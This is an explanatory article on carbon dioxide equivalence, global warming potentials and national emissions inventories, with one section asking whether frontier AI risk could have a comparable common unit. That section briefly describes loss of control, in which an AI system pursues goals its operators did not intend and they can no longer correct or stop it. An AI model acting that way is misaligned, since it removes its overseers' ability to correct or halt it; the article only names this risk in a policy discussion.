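# Carbon dioxide equivalence as the common unit of climate pledges, and whether frontier AI risk could have one

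## Why national climate pledges need a common unit

Countries add up their emissions of different greenhouse gases in a common unit, carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e). They multiply the tonnes of each gas by a factor based on how much heat it traps compared with the same mass of carbon dioxide over a set period, usually 100 years. National emissions accounts, most climate pledges and the UN's yearly reports on whether those pledges are enough all use this unit.

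National climate pledges need a common unit because countries promise to cut different gases. Suppose one country burns less coal and so emits 10 million tonnes (10 Mt) less CO2 a year. Another keeps fewer cattle, which lowers its methane emissions by 0.2 Mt a year. A third has a chemical plant that vents HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, and it starts to destroy 1,000 tonnes of the gas a year. Weight is a poor way to compare these cuts, because a tonne of HFC-23 traps thousands of times more heat than a tonne of CO2. By weight, the third country supplies only about one part in ten thousand of the 10.201 Mt total. To add up the pledges by their effect on warming, countries must first agree how much a tonne of each gas counts relative to a tonne of CO2.

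### The gases and how long they last

Most CO2 from human activity comes from burning coal, oil and gas, and most of the rest comes from clearing forests. Methane comes from livestock, rice fields, landfills and leaks of natural gas. Farm soils give off nitrous oxide when farmers spread fertiliser and manure. The World Meteorological Organization's *Carbon dioxide levels increase by record amount to new highs in 2024* ranks methane and nitrous oxide second and third in importance after CO2. The fluorinated gases, a large family of industrial chemicals that includes HFC-23, escape in much smaller amounts.

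How much a gas affects the climate depends on how strongly it absorbs heat and how long it stays in the air. Allan, Arias and colleagues explain this in *Frequently Asked Questions*, a companion to the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The figures below come from the IPCC's *Lifetimes, Radiative Efficiencies and Metric Values* (2014), the table countries now use for the factors in their UN reports.

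| Gas | Typical human sources | Lifetime (years) | Tonnes of CO2e per tonne, over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | Fossil fuels, forest clearing | No single figure | 1 |
| Methane | Livestock, rice, waste, gas leaks | 12.4 | 28 |
| Nitrous oxide | Fertiliser, manure | 121 | 265 |
| HFC-134a | Refrigeration, car air conditioning | 13.4 | 1,300 |
| HFC-23 | By-product of refrigerant manufacture | 222 | 12,400 |
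| Sulphur hexafluoride | High-voltage electrical equipment | 3,200 | 23,500 |
| Carbon tetrafluoride | Aluminium smelting | 50,000 | 6,630 |

A gas that stays in the air longer does not always have a higher factor. Carbon tetrafluoride lasts 50,000 years, but its factor is about half that of HFC-23. It absorbs less heat at a given concentration, and the factor counts only heat absorbed in the first 100 years, which leaves out nearly all of the gas's life.

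The IPCC's *What Would Happen to Future Climate if We Stopped Emissions Today?* defines a gas's lifetime as the time a pulse of it takes to shrink by a factor of *e*, about 2.72. So 37% of a pulse of methane is still in the air after one lifetime of 12.4 years. For a gas that decays at a steady rate, the share left after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/lifetime), which for methane gives 20% after 20 years and less than 2% after 50. Nitrous oxide decays much more slowly, and about 44% of a pulse remains after a century. These lifetimes are estimates, and the IPCC has since revised them to 11.8 ± 1.8 years for methane and 109 ± 10 years for nitrous oxide.

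CO2 leaves the air through several processes in the ocean and on land, each at its own pace, so it does not follow this curve. After a very large pulse of about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly half is gone within a few decades, but the IPCC estimates that 15 to 40% remains in the atmosphere after 1,000 years.

The difference matters most when emissions continue year after year. Take a country whose cattle emit 1 Mt of methane every year. As methane builds up in the air, more of it decays each year, until decay cancels out the new emissions and the stock levels off at about 12.4 Mt (annual emissions multiplied by methane's lifetime). The herd still keeps the planet warmer than it would otherwise be, but after a few decades it adds little further warming. If a power station emits the same amount of CO2 every year, the stock of that CO2 keeps growing on any timescale that matters to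 policy, because each year's emissions add to what remains of all the earlier ones. Allan and colleagues point out that CO2 concentrations start to fall only when the world's net emissions get close to zero. For the same reason, long-term temperature depends largely on the total CO2 people have ever emitted, and little on when they emitted it.

The effects of stopping emissions differ just as much. If all emissions ended today, methane would fall to near its pre-industrial level in about 50 years, according to the IPCC, while CO2 would "essentially never" do so on timescales relevant to society. Climate scientists therefore call methane a short-lived gas and say that CO2 accumulates. "Short-lived" is a relative term, and sources classify methane differently. WMO lists it among the long-lived greenhouse gases, presumably because it lasts long enough to spread around the globe, while Allan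 and colleagues group it with soot and other pollutants that disappear within days or weeks.

### A shared goal and self-chosen pledges

The Paris Agreement, adopted in 2015, combines a shared goal with pledges that each country writes for itself. *10 Years of the Paris Agreement* (2025), an overview by the US climate policy organisation C2ES, summarises its terms. The goal is to keep global warming well below 2°C, measured from pre-industrial times, and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country decides its own contribution to this goal, rather than being assigned a share. It submits this pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), every five years, and each new one must go further than the last. Countries report on their progress every two years and compare their collective effort with the goal every five years in a "global stocktake".

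Participation is wide, though the United States left in January 2026. UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), from that November's UN climate conference, counts 163 parties with new pledges. The atmosphere responds to total emissions, but each country submits its own pledge in terms it has chosen, so the stocktake depends on someone being able to add the pledges together.

### The sum and what it leaves out

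One multiplies the mass of each gas emitted by the factor for that gas, then adds the results. The rule is to use the 100-year version of the factors. UNFCCC's *Common metrics*, a guide by the secretariat of the UN climate convention, likens the factors to exchange rates. This is a fair comparison, since exchange rates turn holdings in several currencies into one sum.

Consider a country that emits 40 Mt of CO2, 1 Mt of methane and 0.02 Mt of nitrous oxide in a year:

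(40 × 1) + (1 × 28) + (0.02 × 265) = 40 + 28 + 5.3 = 73.3 Mt CO2e

CO2 makes up more than 97% of this country's emissions by weight. Measured in CO2 equivalent, the shares are 55% for CO2, 38% for methane and 7% for nitrous oxide. A government that looked only at weight would overlook the warming caused by its farms, which emit much of the methane and nitrous oxide.

The coal, cattle and chemical pledges can now also be added together. The coal cut is worth 10 Mt CO2e, the methane cut 5.6 Mt and the HFC-23 cut 12.4 Mt, for a total of 28 Mt. The HFC-23 cut is the largest contribution, though it looked negligible at 1,000 tonnes.

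The same arithmetic shows how far the world's pledges go. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the UN Environment Programme's annual report on the gap between pledges and goals, puts global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2e. Current pledges, if fully carried out, would cut emissions by 11 to 15% from that level by 2035, or roughly 6 to 9 billion tonnes. Even keeping the overshoot of 1.5°C to the lowest level UNEP considers possible would require a 45% cut by 2035. Analysts can also estimate the warming that would follow from the pledges. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.6°C by 2100 if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets and do no more.

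A UN synthesis of 154 countries' pledges, which Hürriyet Daily News covered in *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, found a cut of only 6% by 2035, or 9% if countries also meet their conditional targets. UNEP's figure is 11 to 15%. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting year, because the synthesis measures from 2019 and UNEP from 2025. UNEP reports that emissions have grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016. At that rate, they were about 5% higher in 2025 than in 2019, so a cut of 11 to 15% from the 2025 level is a cut of only about 7 to 11% from the 2019 level. The two reports also cover different sets of pledges, so their figures are unlikely to match exactly. Because both reports use the same unit, readers can trace why their figures differ.

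A single total also loses information, including some needed to predict temperature. Suppose a neighbour of the country above has the same total, 73.3 Mt, but emits only CO2. If both carry on unchanged for a century, the first country will have put 4,000 Mt of CO2 into the air and the neighbour 7,330 Mt, much of which will stay there for centuries. The first country's methane in the air will have levelled off early on, and most of it would be gone within a few decades if those emissions stopped. In the short run, however, the first country causes more warming, because methane does most of its warming in the first decades after its release.

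The IPCC presented a similar comparison at a workshop on these conversions. One country permanently cuts its methane emissions by 50 Mt a year. Another cuts CO2 by the amount that the 100-year factor treats as equal, which is 1,350 Mt a year at a more recent factor of 27. After 100 years the two cuts have had similar effects on temperature. But the CO2 cut does less to lower peak warming, because its benefit builds up slowly while the methane cut takes effect within a couple of decades. The conversion leaves out this difference, which is a serious omission for a treaty that aims to limit temperature and the root of the long dispute over how to weigh methane.

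A nearly unchanged total may hide larger changes in its parts. Global emissions in 2025 were about 0.16 billion tonnes lower than in 2024, a change of less than 0.3%, and the figures are uncertain enough that UNEP would not say whether emissions had risen or fallen. Carbon Brief reports that CO2 from fossil fuels rose by 0.4 to 1.1%, and that nitrous oxide and the fluorinated gases rose faster. Methane held steady, and a fall in CO2 from land use, due partly to fewer wildfires, offset the increases. Someone who saw only the total could not tell whether a change came from fewer wildfires or from energy policy.

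The total also can't determine who ought to do more. A cut of 28 Mt CO2e might take enormous effort in a small, poor country and very little in a large, rich one. The UNFCCC says explicitly that conversion factors are tools for carrying out policy and do not set policy goals.

### The same question for frontier AI

Countries now face calls to help reduce another shared risk, the one from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. This risk covers the misuse of these systems to cause mass harm, for example by building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. It also covers loss of control, in which a system pursues goals its operators did not intend and they can no longer correct or stop it, and large accidents, in which a system fails at work many people depend on.

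National contributions could differ at least as much as coal, cattle and refrigerants do. One government might cap the computing power companies use to train a single system. Another might require outside tests before a company releases a model, and a third might fund research into keeping AI systems under human control. Each measure could plausibly lower the risk, but there is no agreed factor for converting a cap on computing power into a number of safety tests, and no total like the 58.4 billion tonnes from which to subtract either. A stocktake could list such pledges, but it could not add them up or show how much remains to be done. Candidates for a unit include computing power itself, the systems' measured capability, the harm experts expect from them, and the effort countries put into safety.

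## How global warming potential is defined and calculated

Global warming potentials (GWPs) are the factors that convert tonnes of a gas into tonnes of CO2 equivalent. A gas's GWP is the radiative forcing from one kilogram of it, summed over a set number of years, divided by the same sum for one kilogram of CO2. Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance that the gas causes, in watts per square metre. Methane's factor of 28 is its 100-year GWP (GWP100) from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, and a reader can reproduce it with a calculator from a few published inputs.

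### The formula

Suppose someone releases one extra kilogram of a gas all at once. The forcing jumps, then fades as the gas leaves the air. Adding up the forcing from the release to a chosen end date gives the absolute global warming potential (AGWP):

AGWP(*H*) = ∫₀ᴴ RF(*t*) d*t*

Here *H* is the time horizon in years and RF(*t*) is the forcing *t* years after the release. The result is in watt-years per square metre per kilogram, which means little to most people. Dividing by the figure for CO2 removes the unit:

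GWP(*H*) = AGWP of the gas(*H*) ÷ AGWP of CO2(*H*)

Myhre, Shindell and colleagues (2013), in *Anthropogenic and Natural Radiative Forcing Supplementary Material*, break the forcing into two parts:

RF(*t*) = *A* × *R*(*t*)

*A* is the radiative efficiency, the forcing from each kilogram in the air. *R*(*t*) is the share of the original kilogram still there after *t* years. For most gases *R*(*t*) is the familiar decay curve, *e*^(−*t*/*τ*) with *τ* for the lifetime, and the sum then has a short solution:

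AGWP(*H*) = *A* × *τ* × (1 − *e*^(−*H*/*τ*))

*A* × *τ* is the total forcing a pulse of gas causes over its whole time in the air, and the bracketed term removes the part that falls after the time horizon. About 44% of a pulse of nitrous oxide is still in the air after 100 years, so GWP100 leaves out the same share of the forcing the pulse will eventually cause.

### Methane's value, step by step

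In the IPCC table, each extra part per billion (ppb) of methane in the air adds 3.63 × 10⁻⁴ watts per square metre. The formula needs this per kilogram. The atmosphere weighs about 5.14 × 10¹⁸ kg, and 1 ppb of methane in it weighs about 2.84 × 10⁹ kg, so the direct effect of a kilogram is:

3.63 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 2.84 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.277 × 10⁻¹³

Methane also causes warming through chemical reactions, which the Fifth report puts at 65% of the direct effect:

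*A* = 1.277 × 10⁻¹³ × 1.65 = 2.107 × 10⁻¹³

With a lifetime of 12.4 years and a horizon of 100:

AGWP = 2.107 × 10⁻¹³ × 12.4 × (1 − *e*^(−100/12.4)) = 2.61 × 10⁻¹²

The figure for CO2 is 9.17 × 10⁻¹⁴, so:

GWP100 = 2.61 × 10⁻¹² ÷ 9.17 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 28.5

The IPCC reports this as 28. The bracket in the methane sum is 0.9997 because almost none of the gas is left after a century. Extending the horizon would add almost nothing to the methane sum in the numerator, while the CO2 sum in the denominator would keep growing. Methane's factor therefore falls as the horizon lengthens, from 84 over 20 years to 28 over 100 years.

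### The decay curve for CO2

A single lifetime can't describe how CO2 leaves the air. About 40% of a pulse is gone after 20 years, as it would be for a gas with a lifetime of 39 years. But only 8% of that gas would remain after a century, compared with about 41% of the CO2 in carbon-cycle models.

Myhre and colleagues use a curve with four terms instead. It comes from a comparison of carbon-cycle models that Joos and colleagues published in 2013:

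*R*(*t*) = 0.2173 + 0.2240*e*^(−*t*/394.4) + 0.2824*e*^(−*t*/36.54) + 0.2763*e*^(−*t*/4.304)

It is as if the kilogram came in four portions, each leaving at its own speed. The portions are a mathematical fit to the models and don't correspond neatly to four natural processes. Adding up each one over 100 years gives its contribution to the total, in kilogram-years (one kilogram in the air for one year):

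| Share of the pulse | Timescale (years) | Kilogram-years over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 21.7% | Does not decay | 21.7 |
| 22.4% | 394.4 | 19.8 |
| 28.2% | 36.54 | 9.7 |
| 27.6% | 4.304 | 1.2 |

The total is 52.4 kilogram-years. Multiplying by CO2's radiative efficiency, 1.75 × 10⁻¹⁵ per kilogram, gives the 9.17 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the methane calculation.

A kilogram of methane in the air causes about 120 times as much forcing as a kilogram of CO2, counting its chemical effects. But each kilogram emitted amounts to only 12.4 kilogram-years in the air, against 52.4 for CO2, so methane's GWP is 120 × 12.4 ÷ 52.4, or about 28.

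### Effects beyond the gas itself

Much of methane's GWP100 comes from its effects on other greenhouse gases. The reactions that break methane down help form ozone and, in the stratosphere, produce water vapour. The Fifth report puts the ozone effect at 50% of methane's direct forcing, with a range of 20 to 80%, and the water vapour effect at 15%. Without these two effects, methane's GWP100 would be about 17.

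Adding methane also slows the removal of the methane already in the atmosphere. Methane breaks down mainly by reacting with the hydroxyl radical, a short-lived and highly reactive molecule, and each extra tonne uses up some of the radical. An added pulse therefore takes longer to clear than the roughly 9.25 years that the average methane molecule lasts. Myhre and colleagues multiply 9.25 by 1.34 to get the 12.4 years. If they had used 9.25 years, the factor would be about 21.

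Nitrous oxide's chemical effects, by contrast, lower its factor. Every 100 extra molecules of the gas lead to about 36 fewer molecules of methane, which reduces the factor by roughly 7%.

Warming also weakens the ability of land and ocean to absorb CO2, so any greenhouse gas indirectly leaves more CO2 in the air. The Fifth report's main values included this feedback for CO2 but not for other gases, which made the comparison inconsistent. The IPCC also published an alternative set that included it for both, in which methane's value was 34. The Sixth report's standard values include it for both. In *The Earth's energy budget, climate feedbacks, and climate sensitivity*, Smith, Nicholls and colleagues (2021) calculate how much a kilogram of methane warms the planet each year, how much CO2 that warming keeps in the air, and how much forcing that CO2 causes by the end of the time horizon. In their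 formula, land and ocean later reabsorb part of the CO2. They took the formula from a 2017 paper by Gasser and colleagues, who found a smaller effect than the IPCC's first attempt suggested.

### Fossil and biogenic methane

Most methane ends up as CO2, and whether that CO2 counts depends on where the carbon came from. A cow's methane contains carbon that grass recently took from the air, so the resulting CO2 adds no new carbon to the atmosphere. Methane from a gas well does add new carbon, because that carbon had been underground for millions of years.

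The Fifth report therefore lists 30 for fossil methane and 28 for other methane. The unrounded values are 29.8 and 28.5, a difference of about 1.3. This difference is a low estimate because the IPCC assumed that half of the carbon in methane settles on the ground as formaldehyde and never becomes CO2. If all of it became CO2, a kilogram of methane would produce 2.75 kg.

The Sixth report gives values of 29.8 for fossil methane and 27.0 for methane from other sources. IPCC's *Tables of greenhouse gas lifetimes, radiative efficiencies and metrics* also lists 27.9 without distinguishing by source, which has confused people who expected one of the other two. The difference of 2.8 between the fossil and non-fossil values is close to the 2.75 kg of CO2 that a kilogram of methane could produce. Probably both values include the CO2 that forms later, and the lower one subtracts the CO2 that plants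 absorbed, in the case of methane from living sources.

The higher methane value can lead to double counting. Some CO2 accounts count all the carbon in the fuel a country uses as CO2, including carbon that leaks out as methane. The IPCC advises using the lower methane value in such cases.

### How the values have changed

The Offset Guide (2019), a reference site on carbon offsets, collects the values from the Second to the Fifth reports. With the Sixth added, the 100-year factors are:

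| IPCC assessment report | Methane | Nitrous oxide |
|---|---|---|
| Second (1995) | 21 | 310 |
| Third (2001) | 23 | 296 |
| Fourth (2007) | 25 | 298 |
| Fifth (2013) | 28 (fossil: 30) | 265 |
| Sixth (2021) | 27.0 (fossil: 29.8) | 273 |

A factor can change because scientists learn more about the gas or about CO2, or because the atmosphere has changed. *Overview* (Fuglestvedt, Reisinger and Korecha, 2023), a set of slides for an IPCC workshop, lists all three among the causes.

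Between the IPCC's Second and Third Assessment Reports, new formulas lowered the estimated forcing of CO2. On its own, this raises the global warming potential of every other gas, because each is measured against CO2. Methane's rose for this reason. Nitrous oxide's fell anyway, because the formulas also lowered its forcing and its estimated lifetime dropped from 120 to 114 years.

Methane's global warming potential rose between the Third and Fourth reports mainly because the IPCC raised its estimate of the water vapour effect from 5% to 15% of the direct forcing. The CO2 figure also changed. Each additional tonne of CO2 has less effect when the air already contains more of it, and IPCC's *Direct Global Warming Potentials* (2007) uses an efficiency 8.7% below the Third report's. But CO2 stays in the air longer in a newer carbon-cycle model, which cancelled most of the difference, and nitrous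 oxide's global warming potential barely changed.

Between its Fourth and Fifth Assessment Reports, the IPCC doubled its estimate of methane's warming effect through ozone, from 25% to 50% of methane's direct effect, and raised its estimate of methane's lifetime from 12 to 12.4 years. Both changes increased methane's global warming potential (GWP), but a rise of about 5% in the CO2 figure, the denominator of every GWP, limited the increase. The same rise lowered nitrous oxide's GWP, as did nitrous oxide's effect on methane, which the IPCC counted for the first time in the Fifth report.

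Between the Fifth and Sixth reports, researchers found that methane absorbs more sunlight than earlier calculations assumed, which raised its forcing by about 25%. Smith and colleagues then subtracted 14% for the way the gas alters temperatures and clouds in the lower atmosphere. Methane's lifetime also fell, to 11.8 years. Overall, its AGWP fell from 2.61 to 2.49 × 10⁻¹², which implies a smaller allowance for ozone and water vapour than the Fifth report's 65%. For nitrous oxide, about three quarters of the rise in GWP from 265 to 273 comes from a lower AGWP for CO2, and the rest from nitrous oxide itself.

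So methane can count for more or less in a country's CO2e total even if the country's emissions stay the same and scientists learn nothing new about methane.

### How uncertain the factors are

These revisions are small compared with the uncertainty the IPCC states. In the Fifth report, the uncertainty in GWP100 is ±40% for methane and ±30% for nitrous oxide at 90% confidence, which gives ranges of about 17 to 39 for methane and about 186 to 345 for nitrous oxide. Every value in the table above falls within these ranges.

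Myhre and colleagues estimate that the CO2 sum is uncertain by 26%, mostly because models disagree about how long the gas stays in the air. The methane sum is uncertain by 29%. Methane's lifetime and its chemical effects contribute about equally to that uncertainty, and its direct absorption contributes less. They treat the errors in the two sums as independent and take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a combined uncertainty of √(26² + 29²) ≈ 39%. They describe the whole exercise as a rough first estimate.

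The estimate for CO2 is the largest source of error in the factors for nearly every gas except methane, and all the factors share that error. If the models overstate how long CO2 lasts, the factors for methane, nitrous oxide and the fluorinated gases are all too low by the same proportion. Two countries with the same mix of gases would still compare correctly, but the total for a country with many cattle would be understated relative to one with many coal plants, because the error would affect most of the first country's total and little of the second's.

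None of these ranges covers the choice of 100 years, which is not a scientific estimate and so has no margin of error.

### From ozone depletion to global warming

Scientists modelled GWP on the ozone-depletion potential, a measure from another environmental treaty. In the 1980s, governments negotiating limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that destroy the ozone layer, needed a way to compare compounds. A compound's ozone-depletion potential is the amount of ozone that a kilogram of it destroys, divided by the amount that a kilogram of CFC-11 destroys.

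CFCs and many of the chemicals that replaced them are also strong greenhouse gases. In 1988 Rogers and Stephens estimated the warming effect of two CFCs relative to others. In April 1990 Fisher and colleagues published warming ratios for CFCs and their substitutes in *Nature*, with a companion paper on the same chemicals' effect on ozone. In the same issue, Lashof and Ahuja extended the idea to methane, nitrous oxide and carbon monoxide, with CO2 as the reference. They estimated that methane has 3.7 times the warming effect of CO2 per molecule, or about 10 times by weight.

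Changing the reference gas to CO2 created a problem that the ozone measure didn't have. CFC-11 and related gases all break down eventually, so a ratio can cover their entire lifetimes. In the modern CO2 curve, 21.7% of an emission never decays, so the sum would grow forever unless somebody chose an end date.

The IPCC's first report, also from 1990, tried time horizons of 20, 100 and 500 years and called them "candidates for discussion". It said there was "no universally accepted methodology" and that it had used a simple approach "to illustrate the difficulties inherent in the concept".

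The physicist Keith Shine led the work on that 1990 chapter. In *Historical Overview and Background*, a talk to UN climate negotiators, Shine (2014) accepted part of the blame for GWP and noted how little research the chapter had to draw on. Shine argued that there was nothing uniquely good about the 100-year version and that its use was arguably an "accident of birth".

IPCC's *Global Warming Potentials and Other Metrics for Comparing Different Emissions* (2007) lists the simplifications in GWP. The metric weights every year up to the horizon equally and excludes later years. It is calculated for a single pulse of emissions, although farms and power stations emit year after year. It measures forcing rather than temperature or damage, and assumes that a given amount of forcing has the same effect on the climate whichever gas causes it. It also uses today's atmosphere as its baseline, though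 the atmosphere will change over the century that the calculation covers.

The IPCC kept GWP anyway. Scientists would have to agree on which harms matter and how much weight to give future years before they could replace forcing with damage, and the 2007 report treats both as value judgements. The IPCC also judged in that report that a policy covering several gases with imperfect factors would very likely do better than one covering CO2 alone. *The Global Warming Potential is Inconsistent with the Physics of Climate Change*, a recent preprint, calls the measure arbitrary and sometimes misleading, and cites the doubts of the 1990 chapter's lead author.

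In 2014, Shine held that GWP100 had made it possible to write climate policy for many gases at once, and that changing to another measure would have drawbacks. But Shine also suspected that scientists and policymakers had become comfortable with GWP100, and that this kept them from looking hard at the alternatives.

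## How countries count their emissions

To apply a conversion factor, a country needs a figure for how many tonnes of each gas it emits. It cannot measure every exhaust pipe, cow and landfill, so it estimates most of its emissions from statistics it already collects, such as fuel sales and livestock numbers. The result is the national inventory, a country's official account of its greenhouse gas emissions and removals. Removals are mostly CO2 that growing forests take up.

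Countries count their emissions using methods from the IPCC's 2006 Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories, which had more than 250 authors and drew over 6,000 review comments (IPCC, 2008). The 2019 Refinement fills gaps, covers new technologies and updates default values where the science has changed significantly (IPCC, 2019). It doesn't replace the 2006 Guidelines (PATPA, *IPCC Releases Update to Its 2006 Guidelines for National GHG Inventories*), and countries use the two together. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules require the 2006 Guidelines and leave the Refinement optional.

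### What an inventory covers

An inventory has four sectors: energy, industrial processes and product use, agriculture and land use (including forestry), and waste. Emissions from one site can fall under more than one sector. For a cement works, countries count the CO2 from burning fuel under energy and the CO2 released by heating limestone under industrial processes.

Each country counts what enters the air from its own territory and the offshore areas it controls. The IPCC adds rules for emissions that cross borders. CO2 from road vehicles belongs to the country that sold the fuel, so if a lorry fills up in Luxembourg and drives across France, the CO2 counts for Luxembourg. Countries report fuel for international shipping and flights separately, outside their totals, which means that no country's total includes it. (A count of AI computing power would need a similar rule for chips that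 stand in one country while a company in another rents them.)

Countries do not count the CO2 from burning wood in their energy sector, because the loss of carbon should already appear in the land sector of the country where the trees grew. A power station that burns imported wood pellets therefore adds almost no CO2 to its own country's total. This rule avoids double counting, but it works only if the exporting country keeps good accounts of its forests.

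Inventories cover only emissions that people cause. On land, these are hard to separate from natural emissions, so the Guidelines treat all emissions and removals on managed land as human-caused.

### Activity data, emission factors and tiers

Most lines of an inventory use one equation:

Emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data describe how much people do something, such as how many tonnes of coal they burn. The emission factor is the amount of gas emitted per unit of that activity. Some sources need other methods. Waste in a landfill gives off methane for years after people bury it, so compilers model its decay. For forests, they can estimate how much carbon the trees and dead wood hold at two dates and take the difference.

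The Guidelines usually offer three levels of detail, called tiers. In Tier 1, a country multiplies its national statistics by a default factor from the IPCC. Tier 2 requires country-specific data, and Tier 3 usually involves detailed modelling. Because the higher tiers cost more, countries use them mainly for key categories, the sources that most affect the emissions total, its trend or its uncertainty. A country that exports dairy would normally use Tier 2 or 3 for its cattle but could use Tier 1 for a minor industrial source.

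### One million dairy cows

Take a herd of one million dairy cows in Western Europe. Microbes in a cow's gut produce methane as they break down feed. The 2006 default factor for this region is 117 kg of methane per cow per year, excluding manure, which has a separate line. The factor rests on a few assumptions about a typical cow, which *Revised methane emissions factors and spatially distributed annual carbon fluxes* lists. She takes in 275.4 megajoules (MJ) of energy a day in her feed, and 6.5% of it leaves as methane. A kilogram of methane contains 55.65 MJ, so:

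275.4 × 0.065 × 365 ÷ 55.65 ≈ 117 kg a year

The inventory line is then:

1,000,000 cows × 117 kg = 117,000 tonnes of methane

117,000 tonnes × 28 ≈ 3.28 Mt CO2e

Under Tier 2, the country calculates feed energy from its own data on the animals' weight, milk yield and diet. The Western European cow in the same 2017 study is slightly heavier than the IPCC's and gives 6,935 kg of milk a year instead of 6,000, so she eats more and emits about 131 kg of methane. Irish Farmers Journal's *Methane emissions from livestock higher than thought except in Europe* puts the increase at 11.6%. The line for the whole herd rises to 3.66 Mt CO2e.

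Better data can also lower the emissions estimate. *Development of tiers 2 and 3 methane emission factors for enteric fermentation* used records and methane measurements from a research herd at Hillsborough in Northern Ireland. The Tier 2 factor for dairy cows was 10.2 kg of methane per cow per year below the Tier 1 default, and the Tier 3 factor was 7.5 kg below it. For a million cows, these differences equal about 0.29 and 0.21 Mt CO2e a year.

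The choice of tier also determines which policies affect the total. Under Tier 1, reported cattle methane changes only when the number of cows does. If farmers switch to a feed that cuts methane by a tenth, a Tier 1 inventory does not count the reduction, nor does it count the extra methane per cow as milk yields rise. A country that plans to meet its pledge through better feed needs at least Tier 2 to count the reduction.

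### Changing the method without changing the trend

Default factors go out of date. The European Environment Agency's *Enteric Fermentation* (2002) gives 100 kg of methane a year for a Western European dairy cow, while the 2006 Guidelines give 117 kg and the 2019 Refinement gives 126 kg. If a country used 100 kg for its early years and 117 kg for later ones, its inventory would show a 17% rise in methane from a herd that had not changed.

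Countries recalculate earlier years whenever they change a method, so that the whole series is as consistent as the data allow. But many countries promise a percentage cut from a base year, and a new estimate for that year changes how many tonnes the promise allows. A government can therefore end up closer to its target, or further from it, without any change in actual emissions.

### How uncertain the tonnes are

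For world totals, the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions gives these margins at 90% confidence:

| Emissions | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| CO2 from fossil fuels and industry | ±8% |
| CO2 from land use | ±70% |
| Methane | ±30% |
| Nitrous oxide | ±60% |
| Fluorinated gases | ±30% |
| All gases, in CO2e | ±11% |

Estimates of fossil CO2 have the smallest margin of error because companies and tax offices record fuel sales, and the carbon in a tonne of coal or oil varies little. Farm emissions are less certain because they depend on living things. The 2006 Guidelines put the uncertainty of Tier 1 livestock factors at 30 to 50%, and of Tier 2 factors at around 20%. The default assumption is that 1% of the nitrogen in fertiliser escapes from soils as nitrous oxide, but the Guidelines give a range of 0.3 to 3%.

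A country's margin therefore depends on its mix of gases. The country in the earlier example emits 40 Mt of CO2, 28 Mt CO2e of methane and 5.3 Mt CO2e of nitrous oxide. If all its CO2 comes from fossil fuels, the world margins apply to it, and the errors are independent, they combine to √(3.2² + 8.4² + 3.2²) ≈ 9.5 Mt, or 13% of its 73.3 Mt total. Most of that margin comes from methane. It does not include the uncertainty in the conversion factors, which is about ±40% for methane.

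An inventory with a margin of 9.5 Mt may still show whether the country has cut 5 Mt, because many of the errors repeat from year to year. If the emission factor for cows is 10% too low in both the first year and the last, a herd that shrinks by a fifth still shows a fall of a fifth in emissions. As long as the method stays the same, inventories usually measure the change in a country's emissions more accurately than their level.

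The quality of the statistics also varies. The supplement to *Chapter 2* of the same 2022 IPCC report describes developed countries' inventories as reliable and up to date. Many developing countries had much looser reporting duties before the Paris rules and still lacked the statistical systems for detailed, timely reports.

### Checking inventories against the air

Researchers also compile inventories without relying on governments. The Emissions Database for Global Atmospheric Research (EDGAR), which supplies much of the data in the 2022 report, covers 228 countries and territories. Comparing a government's inventory with EDGAR can reveal a missing source or an arithmetic mistake. But EDGAR's compilers also multiply activity data by emission factors, following the 2006 Guidelines, so an incorrect factor in the Guidelines may affect both inventories.

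Measurements of the air offer a more independent check. Satellites measure the methane in the air above a region, and researchers use wind models to work out where it came from. Shen and colleagues (2023), in *National quantifications of methane emissions from fuel exploitation*, did this with 22 months of data from TROPOMI, a European satellite instrument. They estimated that the world's oil and gas industry emits 62.7 Mt of methane a year, 30% more than countries had reported to the UN. The gap is more than 14 Mt of methane, or about 0.4 billion tonnes of CO2e. Even the low end of the satellite estimate, which is 11.5 Mt lower, is above the reported total.

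Estimates for oil and gas are especially prone to this error because a few large leaks cause much of the pollution, and an average emission factor for wells or pipelines can easily miss them. The satellite method works poorly under cloud, and where cattle graze among gas wells, the researchers need an existing inventory to help them divide the methane between the two.

### Reporting and review under the Paris Agreement

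Before the Paris Agreement, developed countries submitted an inventory every year, while developing countries included one in reports due every two or four years. Yu, Abdel-Aziz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Enhanced Transparency Framework and Its Modalities*, recount the argument over what should follow. Developed countries wanted one system for everyone, but developing countries wanted to keep the distinction because they had different responsibilities and fewer resources. They compromised on a common set of rules with built-in flexibility, which negotiators called "enhanced" rather than "common" or "differentiated".

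Every two years, each country now submits a biennial transparency report, which contains or accompanies its national inventory and describes progress on its pledge. A team of experts then uses the country's data and documents to review the report against the reporting rules. The experts take no measurements, and the rules bar them from judging whether a pledge is ambitious enough. Other governments can then question the country. At the June 2026 session in Bonn, 37 countries presented their reports and 25 parties sent 148 questions, about half of them on pledges and policies to cut emissions, according to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026).

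The reporting rules give flexibility to developing countries that need it because of limited capacity, and each country judges its own need. A country that uses this flexibility must say which provisions it is applying and why. It may, for example, report only CO2, methane and nitrous oxide instead of all seven gases and groups of gases on the standard list, though it must add any others that its pledge covers. It may also start its yearly series in 2020 instead of 1990, as long as it includes the base year of its pledge. The least developed countries and small island states can also choose when to report.

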